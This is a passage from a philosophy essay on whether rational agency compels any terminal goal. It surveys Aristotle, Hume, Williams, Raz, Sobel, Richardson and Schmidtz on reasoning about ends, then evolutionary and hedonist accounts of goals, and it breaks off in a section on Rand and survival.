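# Does rational agency compel any terminal goal?

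## What is a terminal goal, and what would it take to compel one?

A terminal goal, also called a final or ultimate end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Almost everyone agrees that a choice of means can be irrational. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Lisbon by noon but knowingly boards the train to Madrid is acting irrationally. It is much less clear whether being a rational agent determines any of the agent's terminal goals. Some philosophers hold that every rational agent must have certain terminal goals, or at least ought to have them. Others, following David Hume, hold that reason only helps agents pursue the goals they already have.

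*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an errand to show the difference between instrumental and terminal goals. A man puts his car keys in his pocket so that he can get into his car, drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. If asked why he wants chocolate, he will probably say that he just likes it. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so he takes the keys out of his pocket and has a chocolate pizza delivered. He no longer wants the keys because he wanted them only for the drive, but he still wants chocolate and finds another way to get it.

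Hume gives an older version in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. He wants health because sickness is painful, and he can give no reason for hating pain. But he might also say that he needs his health to do his job, which earns him money, which he uses to get pleasure. Health serves the goal of avoiding pain in the first answer and the goal of pleasure in the second, so a single instrumental goal can serve more than one terminal goal.

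### Where the questions end

Any chain of "what for?" questions stops if one of them has no answer. If every question has an answer, the chain either circles back to an earlier answer or continues forever with new ones.

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle describes a chain of ends in which people make bridles for the sake of riding, and ride for the sake of strategy, whose end is victory. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain". Each want would get its point from the next, and none would have a point of its own. An agent with a finite number of wants also couldn't have an endless chain, because it would need infinitely many.

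Aristotle's argument misses the possibility of a circle. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, points out that a finite chain of goals need not have a last member, because it can loop back on itself. For example, a labourer might work to buy food, buy food to keep up his strength, and keep up his strength to work. Vranas quotes an objection from two commentators on Aristotle, Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe: a person in such a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, because he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that the person might also want some member of the circle for itself, as the labourer might if he enjoys his food.

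This answer works against Aristotle, who was looking for an end that we pursue for the sake of nothing further. It doesn't undermine the claim that people have terminal goals, since a labourer who enjoys his food has one. An agent would have none only if all its wants formed circles in which nothing was wanted for its own sake. Such an agent seems pointless and is perhaps hard to believe in, but the description isn't contradictory. So the regress of ends gives good reason to expect terminal goals in any agent whose wanting has a point, but it doesn't prove that every possible agent has one.

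The regress also does not show that all chains stop at the same place. Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, among others, accused Aristotle of inferring this from the fact that every chain stops somewhere. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, illustrates the error with fathers. All fathers have a child, but it does not follow that all fathers have the same child.

Vranas defends Aristotle by reading him as making two separate suppositions, that there is some end for the sake of which we pursue everything, and that there is some end which we pursue for the sake of nothing further. Together they yield a single supreme end. Call the end for which we pursue everything *a*. We pursue every other end for the sake of *a*, so only *a* could be pursued for the sake of nothing further. If we also pursued everything for the sake of another end *b*, we would pursue *a* for the sake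 of *b*, which would contradict the second supposition. The inference is valid, but it takes the universal end as a premise. Aristotle leaves room for several ends in chapter 7. On the reading in *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, our purposes form branching trees with one highest good at the top of each, and there may be more than one tree.

Whatever Aristotle meant, anyone who asks about agents in general risks committing this fallacy. Even if every agent has some terminal goal, it does not follow that all agents share one. One agent's only terminal goal may be to eat chocolate, while another's may be to prove a theorem.

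### What a terminal goal need not be

A terminal goal can also be useful for something else. Aristotle observes that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue for themselves, since we would choose each of them even if nothing came of it, but that we also choose them for the sake of happiness. He calls an end "final without qualification" only if we always want it for itself and never for anything further, and he thinks happiness is such an end. Under the looser definition used here, a goal is terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake, whatever else it may be good for. Vranas borrows from the Aristotle scholar C. D. C. Reeve the case of a cellist who plays for the sake of playing and also to contribute to a string quartet. Her playing is part of the quartet's performance, whereas the drive to the supermarket only causes what comes after it. Means that are part of their ends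 are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a pianist who plays a single measure of a sonata as a means to playing the whole.

An agent can have several terminal goals, and one can outweigh another. Yudkowsky imagines wanting to give his sister penicillin because it will cure her pneumonia. He wants the penicillin as a means to saving her life, which he values for its own sake. Yet he would not save her if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, because he values other things for their own sake too. It would be odd to conclude that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means to something else.

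He uses a small piece of decision theory to keep this straight. Let U(o) be a number for how much the agent wants outcome *o*, and let P(o|a) be the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes action *a*. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Give "sister lives" a utility of 1 and "sister dies" a utility of 0. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent administers the drug. Penicillin appears nowhere in U. Its whole appeal comes from P, and if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the appeal would vanish with no change in U at all. To bring in the black hole, one lists "sister lives and the Earth is destroyed" as an outcome of its own, with a very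 low utility. The model is an idealisation, and people do not carry such tables of numbers about with them. But it does locate the distinction: terminal goals belong with what an agent wants of outcomes, and instrumental goals depend on its beliefs about what leads to what.

An agent may also be unable to say what its terminal goals are. A campaigner who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may think that reducing crime is her terminal goal, and only on reflection notice that she wants less crime because she wants people to live and be happy. Yudkowsky thinks that people mostly cannot list what they want for its own sake, and have to work it out by asking themselves what they would do in hypothetical cases, a process prone to error. Aristotle similarly observed that the same man often identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

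The claim that an agent wants something for its own sake is easy to confuse with the claim that the thing has intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains as the value a thing has "in itself". The first claim describes the agent rather than the thing, so someone could want a worthless object for its own sake, or be indifferent to a valuable one.

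### Agents, practical reason and norms

An agent here is a being that acts intentionally. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, explain that when someone acts intentionally, their conception of the action guides their bodily movement as it unfolds. Walking to the shops involves such a conception, unlike sneezing. They compare an intention to an architect's blueprint, since builders change a building that doesn't match its blueprint. A belief is more like a sketch of a finished building, which has to be changed if it doesn't match what is there. Some philosophers also require, for instance, that an agent can step back and reflect on its own motives. Whether rational agency compels any terminal goal can depend on how much the definition of an agent includes.

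Practical reason is the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do, while theoretical reason is the capacity to work out what to believe. Practical reason is practical both because it is about action and because it often leads people to act.

People often, but not always, do what they judge they should. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who judges that she should get back to work on her conference paper but reads her mystery novel for another hour. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or *akrasia*. The example helps distinguish a norm, which is a standard that someone can meet or fail to meet, from a cause, which makes something happen. Tiredness and a good plot may fully explain why she keeps reading without settling whether she ought to. The approaching conference is a normative reason for her to work, meaning that it counts in favour of working whether or not it motivates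 her.

### Three ways to compel a goal

With these terms in hand, the claim that something compels a terminal goal can mean three quite different things.

The compulsion might be causal, meaning that something causes every agent to have the goal. Suppose a pollutant gets into all the world's water and makes everyone who drinks it want to hum for its own sake. Every agent would then have this goal, and none could help it. Hume's account of moral taste is also causal in this sense, since he traces our sentiments of approval and blame to the "internal frame and constitution of animals".

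The goal might instead be constitutive of agency, so that a being without it would not count as an agent. Philosophers call this a constitutive aim, and the usual model is a game. Someone who slides chess pieces around the board to make a pretty pattern, without aiming at checkmate, is not playing chess, even if every move is legal. A modest suggestion about agency is that part of intending anything is having some tendency to take the means to one's ends. A man who says he intends to go shopping on Wednesday, but has no tendency to do anything about it, hardly intends it. This tendency is not a terminal goal, but it illustrates a constitutive claim about agents.

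Finally, the compulsion might be normative, meaning that an agent could lack the goal but would be making a mistake. If parents ought to care about their children whatever the parents themselves want, then a father who cares nothing for his child is making a mistake in what he cares about. He is still an agent, and he may plan his days very well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on instrumental rationality describes a drinker who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that holds petrol. She is wrong about the means, and better information would correct her. The entry also describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. His intention to press it fits his desire and his beliefs. He ought to press it if what an agent ought to do depends only on what it most wants, but presumably not if it depends on what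 is valuable independently of anyone's wants. To show that a terminal goal is normatively compelled, one would have to find either a mistake or a hidden incoherence in agents like the madman, who have their facts right.

None of the three kinds of compulsion implies either of the others. If a contaminant in the water made every agent want to hum, an agent who had drunk only clean water instead would not want to hum. She would still be an agent, and it would be strange to accuse her of an error. So a cause can give every agent a goal that neither the definition of agency nor the norms of action require.

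A constitutive aim carries no norm with it. The pattern-maker at the chessboard, for example, may have every reason to prefer making patterns to playing chess. Constitutive compulsion also does not require a cause common to all agents. All bachelors are unmarried because the word applies only to unmarried men, not because some force kept them all single. Similarly, if every agent had some goal only because nothing without it counts as an agent, it would not follow that anything had pushed any being towards that goal.

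The indifferent father is an example of the remaining case, normative compulsion alone. If his indifference is a mistake, he is still an agent when he makes it, and nothing has caused him to have the concern he lacks. Normative and constitutive compulsion conflict when both are taken strictly, because if a being without the goal is not an agent, there is no agent to make the mistake.

Philosophers and others have proposed five main sources for a compelled goal. The first is biology, since evolution or the nature of life might give every living agent a goal such as survival. The second is logic, since an agent whose preferences and beliefs are fully consistent might be able to have only certain ends. The third is practical reason, since an agent might commit itself to some end by deliberating or acting at all. The fourth is objective value, since some things may be worth pursuing whatever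 anyone wants, and a rational agent might have to pursue them. The fifth is intelligence, since a sufficiently intelligent agent might arrive at certain goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies this last proposal in his orthogonality thesis, which claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

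## Can reason judge terminal goals, or only the means to them?

Hume gave the best-known argument that reason cannot determine what an agent should want for its own sake. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he attacks the popular idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person, and that a good person lets reason win. He counts desires and aversions as passions, along with emotions such as anger, so his claims about the passions also apply to terminal goals.

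Hume argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, and he calls reason "the slave of the passions". A merchant adds up his accounts to find out how much will settle a debt, but the arithmetic guides him only because he wants to pay. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another doesn't affect what we do unless we care about the cause or the effect.

### Why Hume thinks no desire is contrary to reason

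Even if reasoning can't produce a desire, it might still show that a desire is mistaken. Hume has a second argument against this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is how we discover what is true and what is false, so a state of mind can be contrary to reason only if it can be false.
2. A state of mind can be false only if it represents something, since to be false is to fail to match what one represents.
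3. A passion doesn't represent anything. Hume says that his anger refers to nothing beyond itself, any more than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.
4. So no passion is in itself contrary to reason.
5. A passion can, however, depend on a belief, and the belief can be false.
6. So we can call a passion unreasonable only when a false belief comes with it, and even then the fault is in the belief.

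The false belief may be about the thing desired or about the means to it. In Hume's example, someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and his longing stops once he is convinced that it doesn't. Someone may also take a medicine because he wrongly believes it will treat his illness. If he has no false belief of either kind, reasoning has nothing to correct.

Hume accepts that, on his view, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason. Nor is it contrary to reason for him to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease, or to prefer a good he knows is smaller to a greater one. The last example means that prudence has no special standing. Someone who doesn't care about his own future makes no more of a mistake, in Hume's sense, than someone who doesn't care about anybody else's.

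Hume traces approval and blame to our sentiments, so he can find a man who would let the world be destroyed to avoid a scratch on his finger as monstrous as anyone else does. He denies only that the man has made a mistake that reasoning could correct.

The argument also excuses more than most of Hume's followers would like. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, imagines a man who wants to be rid of a toothache and knows that aspirin, and nothing else, would cure it. Taking one would not interfere with anything else he wants, yet he doesn't find it advisable. Fehige suspects that the toothache is the least of his problems. But the man has his facts about teeth and aspirin right, so it is hard to see how Hume could call him unreasonable. Someone who thinks the man irrational needs a requirement to take the means to one's goals, and Hume's argument doesn't supply one. (Christine Korsgaard has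 argued from a similar starting point that instrumentalism undermines itself.)

Suppose pain is worth avoiding, whatever anyone wants. A desire for pain would still not be false, because desires can't be true or false. But there would be a truth that counted against it, and perhaps we could discover that truth by reasoning. Hume's argument rules this out only if there are no such truths or reasoning can't find them. He believed something like this, and his remark that no "ought" follows from an "is" is often read that way, but Derek Parfit and others reject that view.

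### The shopper and the detective

Premise 3 is hard to accept as Hume states it. People are usually angry at someone about something, and a desire for peace is surely about peace in a way that a person's height isn't about anything. Modern Humeans mostly concede that desires represent things, but say that desires and beliefs have different "directions of fit". Beliefs are supposed to match the world, while desires aim at changing the world to match them.

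The standard illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might end up identical. Suppose both include "butter", but the shopper's basket contains margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word to "margarine", but the shopper can correct his only by going back for the butter.

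A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's. A mismatch with the world makes a belief wrong but not a desire, since the person just has something left to do. This gives Hume a better premise 3, that a terminal goal can be about something, and even go unachieved forever, without being false.

Fehige is sympathetic to Hume but thinks that direction of fit doesn't help explain what it is rational to do. He finds the word "should" ambiguous in the claim that the world should match our desires. It might mean only that people tend to act on their desires, but a tendency to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. Or it might mean that it is rational for people to act on their desires. That reading uses rationality to define desire, so it would be circular to then define rational action as whatever serves our desires. Fehige would rather define desire by feeling.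 On his view, someone wants a thing if the thought of it would please her once she pictured it fully and vividly.

That is a good objection to building a theory of rational action on direction of fit, but Hume's argument depends only on the observation that a mismatch between a desire and the world is not an error in the desire. The shopper's list illustrates this on either reading of "should".

The more serious limitation is that a shopping list can be bad without being false. If it has "nothing with nuts" at the top and "almond cake" at the bottom, the shopper ought to rewrite it, although no entry misdescribes anything. Desires and intentions might be faulty in the same way, by failing to fit together. A list might also be bad because the things on it aren't worth buying. Hume's opponents and defenders disagree about whether a terminal goal can be bad in that way, and the comparison with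 lists doesn't settle the question.

### Reasons and what an agent already cares about

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams starts from a simple model, on which someone has a reason to do something if it would serve one of his desires, and then improves it. His example is the drinker described earlier, who mistakes petrol for gin. The man's false belief explains why he reaches for the bottle, but Williams thinks it would be odd to say that he has a reason to drink what is in it, when he only thinks he has one. An agent can also have a reason without knowing it. If the man's gin is in the next cupboard, he has a reason to open that cupboard, whatever he believes.

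So an agent's reasons depend on what he would be moved to do if he had the facts right and thought the matter through. In Williams's later wording, someone has a reason to act only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to that action from the motivations he already has. Williams calls these motivations the agent's subjective motivational set, or S. Besides desires in the ordinary sense, S includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation.

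He also defines deliberation broadly. It includes finding means, fitting several things into one day, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination. A man who longs to live in the country may picture the February evenings there in enough detail to stop wanting it, and another may picture a life he had never considered and start to want it. Deliberation can therefore add members to S and remove them, which Hume's merchant does not do when he works out his accounts.

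Williams denies that there are "external" reasons, which would apply to an agent whether or not he could reach them by reasoning from what he already cares about. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates military life and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that a reason has to be something a person could act on, so it must be capable of explaining what he does. The family tradition can't explain Owen's enlisting if he doesn't care about it. It could do so if he came to believe that it gave him a reason. Bullying might make him believe this, but his family think he would believe it if he considered the matter properly. Williams replies that if proper consideration led Owen to this belief from something he already cared about,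 the reason was internal all along. If it started from nothing he cared about, Williams can't see how reasoning could have given him the new motivation.

John McDowell, a critic of Williams's argument, denies that the change has to come through reasoning. A conversion or a better upbringing might lead someone to see a reason that was there all along. The argument works against people who call Owen irrational, but it is weaker against someone who says only that he fails to see a reason.

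The argument also doesn't rule out a terminal goal common to all agents. If sound deliberation could lead from every possible motivational set to the same goal, every agent would have an internal reason to adopt it. Kantians believe something like this is true of morality, and Williams acknowledged that his account leaves them free to argue for it. He thought their arguments failed, and that the conclusions an agent can reach by deliberating depend on the motivations it starts with.

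### Is reasoning about means a special kind of reasoning?

Fehige defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. It is attractive partly because even people who otherwise disagree about ethics accept that we should take the means to our goals. That requirement therefore seems to be the uncontroversial core of practical reason, and anyone who thinks reason can also judge goals has to prove it.

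Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that there is no such separate core. He thinks philosophers have confused two things. One is the reason we have to take some means, which he derives from the value of what it leads to. He imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so it would make no sense to say she has no reason to buy food, whatever her goals are. Conversely, a would-be murderer doesn't acquire a reason to buy poison by making it his goal to kill someone.

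Something has also gone wrong when a person doesn't pursue her own goals. Suppose a woman has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. This is a fault whether or not the car is worth having. Raz thinks her capacity to recognise and respond to reasons isn't working properly. People also use this capacity when they adopt goals. A lecturer who cares about teaching well, and believes this requires detailed comments on essays, may be too weak-willed to write any. Another lecturer may believe he ought to care about teaching but be too weak-willed to start caring. Raz thinks both fall short of the same standard, although the first fails to take a means and the second fails to adopt a goal. Chronic dithering can likewise make someone miss the chance to pursue a goal, or keep her from ever settling on one.

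David Sobel, who thinks that all our reasons rest on our own concerns, replied in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005). He points out that the second lecturer may be failing to take a means after all, if one of his goals is to adopt the goals he thinks he should. Even if he isn't, Sobel thinks we could keep instrumental rationality by extending it to cover people who don't follow their own advice about what to aim at. This failing would still be distinct from being wrong about what is valuable. Sobel compares it to the difference between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. Logicians can agree that an argument is valid while disagreeing about its premises, and we can likewise agree that someone has failed by his own standards without agreeing on what is worth doing.

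In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz calls this "playing with words". If the same standards govern all practical thought, he sees no point in calling them instrumental. He adds that a ditherer isn't ignoring her own advice, since she hasn't decided what to advise. That seems right about the ditherer, but the lecturer has decided, and Sobel's description fits him well.

Raz also denies that it is always irrational to have a goal and intend no means to it. Someone may plan to retire to the seaside in twenty years, do nothing about it for ten, and then drop the idea without ever having been irrational. So the supposedly uncontroversial requirement to intend the means to one's goals is difficult even to state.

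Whoever is right about the label, the lecturer who can't bring himself to care is a problem for the strictest form of instrumentalism, because he seems irrational for lacking a goal. But this criticism relies on his own belief that he ought to care. A colleague who sees nothing in teaching and doesn't think he ought to care is not irrational in this way. To fault him or Annabel, one has to say that some things are worth caring about whatever the agent thinks. Raz assumes from the outset, without argument, that there are non-instrumental reasons of this kind. Instrumentalists would call Annabel a dreadful mother but deny that she is making a mistake in reasoning.

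### Giving up one goal for the sake of others

Fehige thinks that, for an instrumentalist, some of what a person wants can give him a reason to stop wanting something else. A smoker who wants to live a long time has a reason to get rid of his desire for cigarettes, and a man in love with someone who will never love him back has a reason to get over her. Critics sometimes accuse instrumentalists of leaving people stuck with whatever they happen to want, which Fehige thinks is plainly wrong.

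Fehige thinks this is the only kind of reason to change a basic desire. On this view, wanting to collect stamps is no more or less rational than wanting to collect coins. If someone really wanted to count blades of grass, and doing so didn't interfere with anything else she wanted, it would be rational for her to count them.

He goes further and recommends adjusting our desires so that more of them come true. He quotes with approval the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's advice to want things to happen as they do happen. If reason required this, it would come close to prescribing the same goal to everyone, namely whatever is going to happen anyway.

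But an ordinary goal gives an agent no reason to take this advice. Suppose a father wants his daughter to recover from an illness, and a doctor offers him a pill that would make him want her to stay ill. His new desire would be much more likely to come true, but the pill would do nothing to help his daughter recover, which is what he wants now. Fehige notes that changing one's desires is often painful and burdensome, and that a drastic enough change would leave a different person in one's place. The father has a simpler objection. He has a reason to take the pill only if he also wants, separately, to have satisfied desires. The smoker is different because he gives up cigarettes for something he already wants.

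### Finding out what a vague goal amounts to

Reasoning towards a new goal is different from discarding one. Aristotle says that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. Aurel Kolnai answered him in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and David Wiggins developed a related idea in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1976). Wiggins observes that the doctor's case is unusual because the doctor already knows what he is trying to bring about. More often, people want something like a good life, a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, and can't yet look for the means because they don't know what would count as getting it. They first have to find a good specification of what they want.

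Suppose a woman has a free month and wants an interesting holiday. She considers walking in Norway, imagines it in some detail, and notices that she is bored by the second day. She remembers that she enjoyed earlier trips most when she was talking to people, so she decides to spend the month in Bologna, speaking only Italian. There is no point in looking up trains until she has decided this. The train is a means to Bologna, but the month in Bologna is what her interesting holiday will consist of, not a means to it, and she may want it entirely for its own sake.

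Henry Richardson turned this into a general theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To specify a goal is to narrow it by adding detail (where, when, how, for whom), so that anyone who achieves the narrower goal also achieves the original. Many specifications pass that test, and Richardson thinks we should choose among them by how well they fit with our other goals. The method can also remove conflicts between goals. Someone who wants to be both loyal to her friends and honest may find that the two clash, and decide that the loyalty she cares about never included lying to the police for them.

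Specifying a goal can produce a new terminal goal, even though it leaves the original goal unexamined. As Schmidtz (2008) points out in *Choosing Ends*, a man can ask himself whether a maroon tie is the right choice without asking whether he should be wearing a suit. The woman in the example likewise never asks whether to want an interesting holiday. This is a reason to doubt that specification is really reasoning about ends. But "a good life" is a less definite goal than wearing a suit, and a person who works out that a good life for her would be one spent looking after animals has an aim she didn't have before.

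Fehige discusses Richardson's story of a politician who plans to help the homeless to impress voters. As the politician thinks about their situation, it begins to appal him, and the idea of using them for his campaign disgusts him. By the end he wants to help them whether or not it gets him elected. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end by deliberating. Fehige doubts that the end is new. On his definition of desire, the politician has discovered an end he had all along, since it was already true that a vivid enough thought of helping the homeless would please him. Fehige asks in what sense anyone could have desired a thing if he would stop desiring it as soon as he considered it more closely.

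The two readings agree about what the politician should now do. Richardson's is closer to how we normally talk, since few people would say that the politician had wanted to help the homeless for their own sake while he was planning to exploit them. Fehige's definition makes it almost impossible for an agent to reach a new desire just by thinking, because whatever it would want after thinking counts as something it already wanted.

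On either reading, people who thought the matter over could still reach different goals. Another politician might picture the same people sleeping in the same doorways and feel nothing. Fehige says explicitly that some people might rationally change their minds after such an exercise and others might rationally not. Specification can also lead people to different goals. Of two people who want a good life, one could specify it as life in a monastery and the other as life in a restaurant kitchen, and each specification could fit perfectly with whatever else that person wants. Nearly everyone may share a goal as vague as "a good life", but that is because it leaves open almost every question about how to live.

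### How Kate came to want to be a surgeon

Schmidtz has a different explanation of how someone can reason her way to a terminal goal, and it uses only the means-end reasoning that instrumentalists accept. As a teenager, Kate has no idea what to do with her life, but she knows that she wants a career and the goals that come with one. Eventually she decides on surgery and goes to medical school. Years later she practises surgery for its own sake.

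As a teenager, Kate wanted to settle on a career. Schmidtz calls this goal a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because one achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Choosing surgery was a good means to that end, so the choice was rational.

Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing surgery as a goal can differ from her later reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be an instrumental goal for her. He gives himself as an example. He writes partly because he loves writing, but he may have cultivated that love because he knew that good things happen to people who have it, such as getting a job at a research university. It doesn't follow that he writes only for his career, or that he must lose interest when he retires.

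The difference becomes clear when the earlier goal disappears. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason left to be a surgeon. But her teenage goal of settling on a career disappeared when she achieved it, and she still has her reasons to operate.

Schmidtz grants that Kate still values having a career, but he distinguishes valuing something from having it as a goal to pursue. He values his car all the time, but it becomes something to pursue only if the handbrake fails and it starts rolling down a hill. Kate likewise already has a career, so she can value having one without it being a goal she pursues.

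The objection is harder to answer for a broader goal. Schmidtz thinks that wanting a career, a spouse or a cause are all ways of wanting to find things to live for. Kate has finished choosing a career, but that broader search may never end, so perhaps she performs surgery to have something to live for, and it isn't a terminal goal after all. Schmidtz replies that even the broader want can be satisfied, because a person can already have so much to live for that she ought to turn down a wonderful new project. Even if the want persisted, the objection wouldn't succeed, since a goal can be terminal and also useful for something else. The objection would have to show that Kate now wants surgery only as a means, which is a question about her psychology. Most people know someone who took up an occupation for the money or to fill the time and became devoted to it.

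Kate may just want things to live for, or she may want them because they strengthen her will to survive, and she wants to survive. In the second case, she has no further reason for wanting to survive, but Schmidtz thinks this can change. Once she loves surgery, she also needs to stay alive to do it. Each goal in the resulting circle then has some justification from another, so survival is no longer something she merely happens to want. He compares the initial goal of survival to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind.

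Schmidtz claims that choosing a final end can be rational because the choice serves other goals the agent has at the time. He doesn't claim that the end itself is rational, so an instrumentalist can accept his whole account. The account refutes the assumption that if reason deals only with means, no one could reason her way to a terminal goal.

It also doesn't favour surgery over other careers. Kate could have tried to become an astronaut or a jazz guitarist, and either would have achieved her goal of settling on a career. Schmidtz does think some choices are better than others. A good one gives a person a lot to live for, suits her talents and is difficult enough to hold her interest. Kate's friends find her guitar playing intolerable, which is a reason for her to prefer medicine. But it is a reason only because of her talents and her wish to be good at what she does, which is another goal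 that she didn't choose. A better guitarist could reason the same way and choose music. If several careers suited Kate equally well, Schmidtz thinks it would be rational for her simply to pick one and hope to grow into it.

Some agents might have no use for such reasoning. An agent that wanted from the beginning to prove theorems, and always had more to prove, would not need to find another goal. Schmidtz says his account is meant to show how a person could come to have rationally chosen ends, and he doubts that everyone acquires them this way. The process also needs some desire to start it, such as a desire for happiness, for relief from boredom or, in his main example, for survival. It could not begin in someone who had no wish to live and no other desire that could start it.

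## Does biology give living agents a terminal goal?

Almost everyone has a desire to survive that they didn't reason their way to, presumably because of how our species evolved. So biology might give every living agent a terminal goal before the agent does any reasoning. The usual candidates are reproduction, pleasure, survival and flourishing. In each case the claim could be causal or normative.

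### Reproduction

A trait becomes more common through natural selection when members of a population differ in it, their offspring tend to inherit it, and those who have it leave more offspring than those who don't. This doesn't require any organism to want offspring. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, mentions the Venus flytrap, which snaps shut on insects. Snapping shut helps the plant survive and reproduce, even though it doesn't want anything.

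In animals that want things, selection can favour some wants over others. For our distant ancestors, a sweet taste usually meant ripe fruit, which is a good source of energy. Those who liked sweetness ate more fruit and tended to have more surviving children. The children inherited the liking for sweetness, not a desire for energy or for spreading their genes. This difference hardly mattered when sweet things were nearly always nourishing, but now people enjoy artificially sweetened drinks that contain almost no energy, and crave cake when their doctors have told them that it is ruining their health.

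An instrumental goal loses its appeal when the agent learns that it no longer serves its purpose, as the car keys did after the earthquake in Yudkowsky's example. If people wanted sugar only as a means to an unconscious goal of spreading their genes, they would stop liking the taste of a sweetener when they learned that it has no calories, but they don't. Contraception is a clearer case, because a couple who wanted sex only as a means to reproduction would lose interest in it once they started using contraception, and most couples don't. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

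A few people may want as many descendants as possible as an end in itself, so the goal is possible. But not all living agents want this. Even the common desire for children is usually a desire to bring up a child, which adoption can satisfy.

Evolution has no intentions for us to go against, which weakens the normative claim that we ought to reproduce because evolution made us for that. Even if it had intentions, they wouldn't settle what we ought to want. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, and she becomes a dentist. She may disappoint them without being mistaken about what to want.

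### Pleasure

Psychological hedonism is the theory that the only things people want for their own sake are their own pleasure and freedom from pain. It is a causal claim about motives, and it doesn't imply that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting. The evidence about sugar and contraception doesn't count against it, since people might want cake and sex for the pleasure.

Examples of self-sacrifice don't easily refute the theory. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, a hedonist can say that he couldn't bear the thought of living with the guilt.

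Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that pleasure often depends on wanting something other than pleasure. We enjoy eating food but wouldn't enjoy swallowing a stone, he thought, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Similarly, a football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, while her husband, who doesn't care about football, feels nothing watching the same match.

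The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson reply in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism. Butler shows that people want food, which no hedonist denies, but not that they want it for its own sake. A hungry man might want food only because he expects eating it to feel good. The football supporter is a harder case for the hedonist, because it is difficult to see how a win could delight her if she had cared only about the delight. But not all pleasures depend on a prior desire, since one can enjoy the smell of lilac without having wanted to smell it.

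Sober and Wilson base their own argument against hedonism on how evolution would have got parents to look after their children. A purely hedonistic parent who sees her child in danger will help only if the sight makes her feel bad and she thinks that helping will make her feel better. If she wanted the child to be safe for its own sake, knowing about the danger would be enough. The hedonistic arrangement has more steps, so more can go wrong. She might not feel bad enough, or she might find that a drink relieves the feeling just as well as helping. A parent with both kinds of desire would be more reliable still, because either could make her help if the other failed.

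Sober and Wilson add that a parent's desire for her child's safety would have evolved easily and taken few resources to maintain, since even a hedonistic parent needs to keep track of how her child is doing. They conclude that natural selection probably gave us terminal goals besides pleasure.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that the hedonistic parent might be more reliable than this suggests. If evolution had given her an innate belief that helping would make her feel better, and had made that belief resistant to contrary evidence, she wouldn't turn to drink instead. Selection also often produces designs that are just good enough. So Sober and Wilson's argument makes hedonism less likely but doesn't refute it.

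Street suggests that part of what makes a sensation a pain is that the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it as a reason to do whatever would stop it. Some patients report after surgery or medication that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. On Street's definition, that sensation is no longer a pain. If she is right, every creature in pain necessarily has some inclination to make it stop. But this follows from the definition of pain, not from what it is to be an agent, so an agent might still never feel pain, or might care about other things more.

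### Survival

The novelist Ayn Rand tried to derive a terminal goal from the nature of life. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, Rand (1961) defines a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep" and argues that an agent can act for a value only if it faces an alternative. She thinks the fundamental alternative is existence or nonexistence, and that only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never ceases to exist, whereas an organism dies if it stops doing what keeps it alive.

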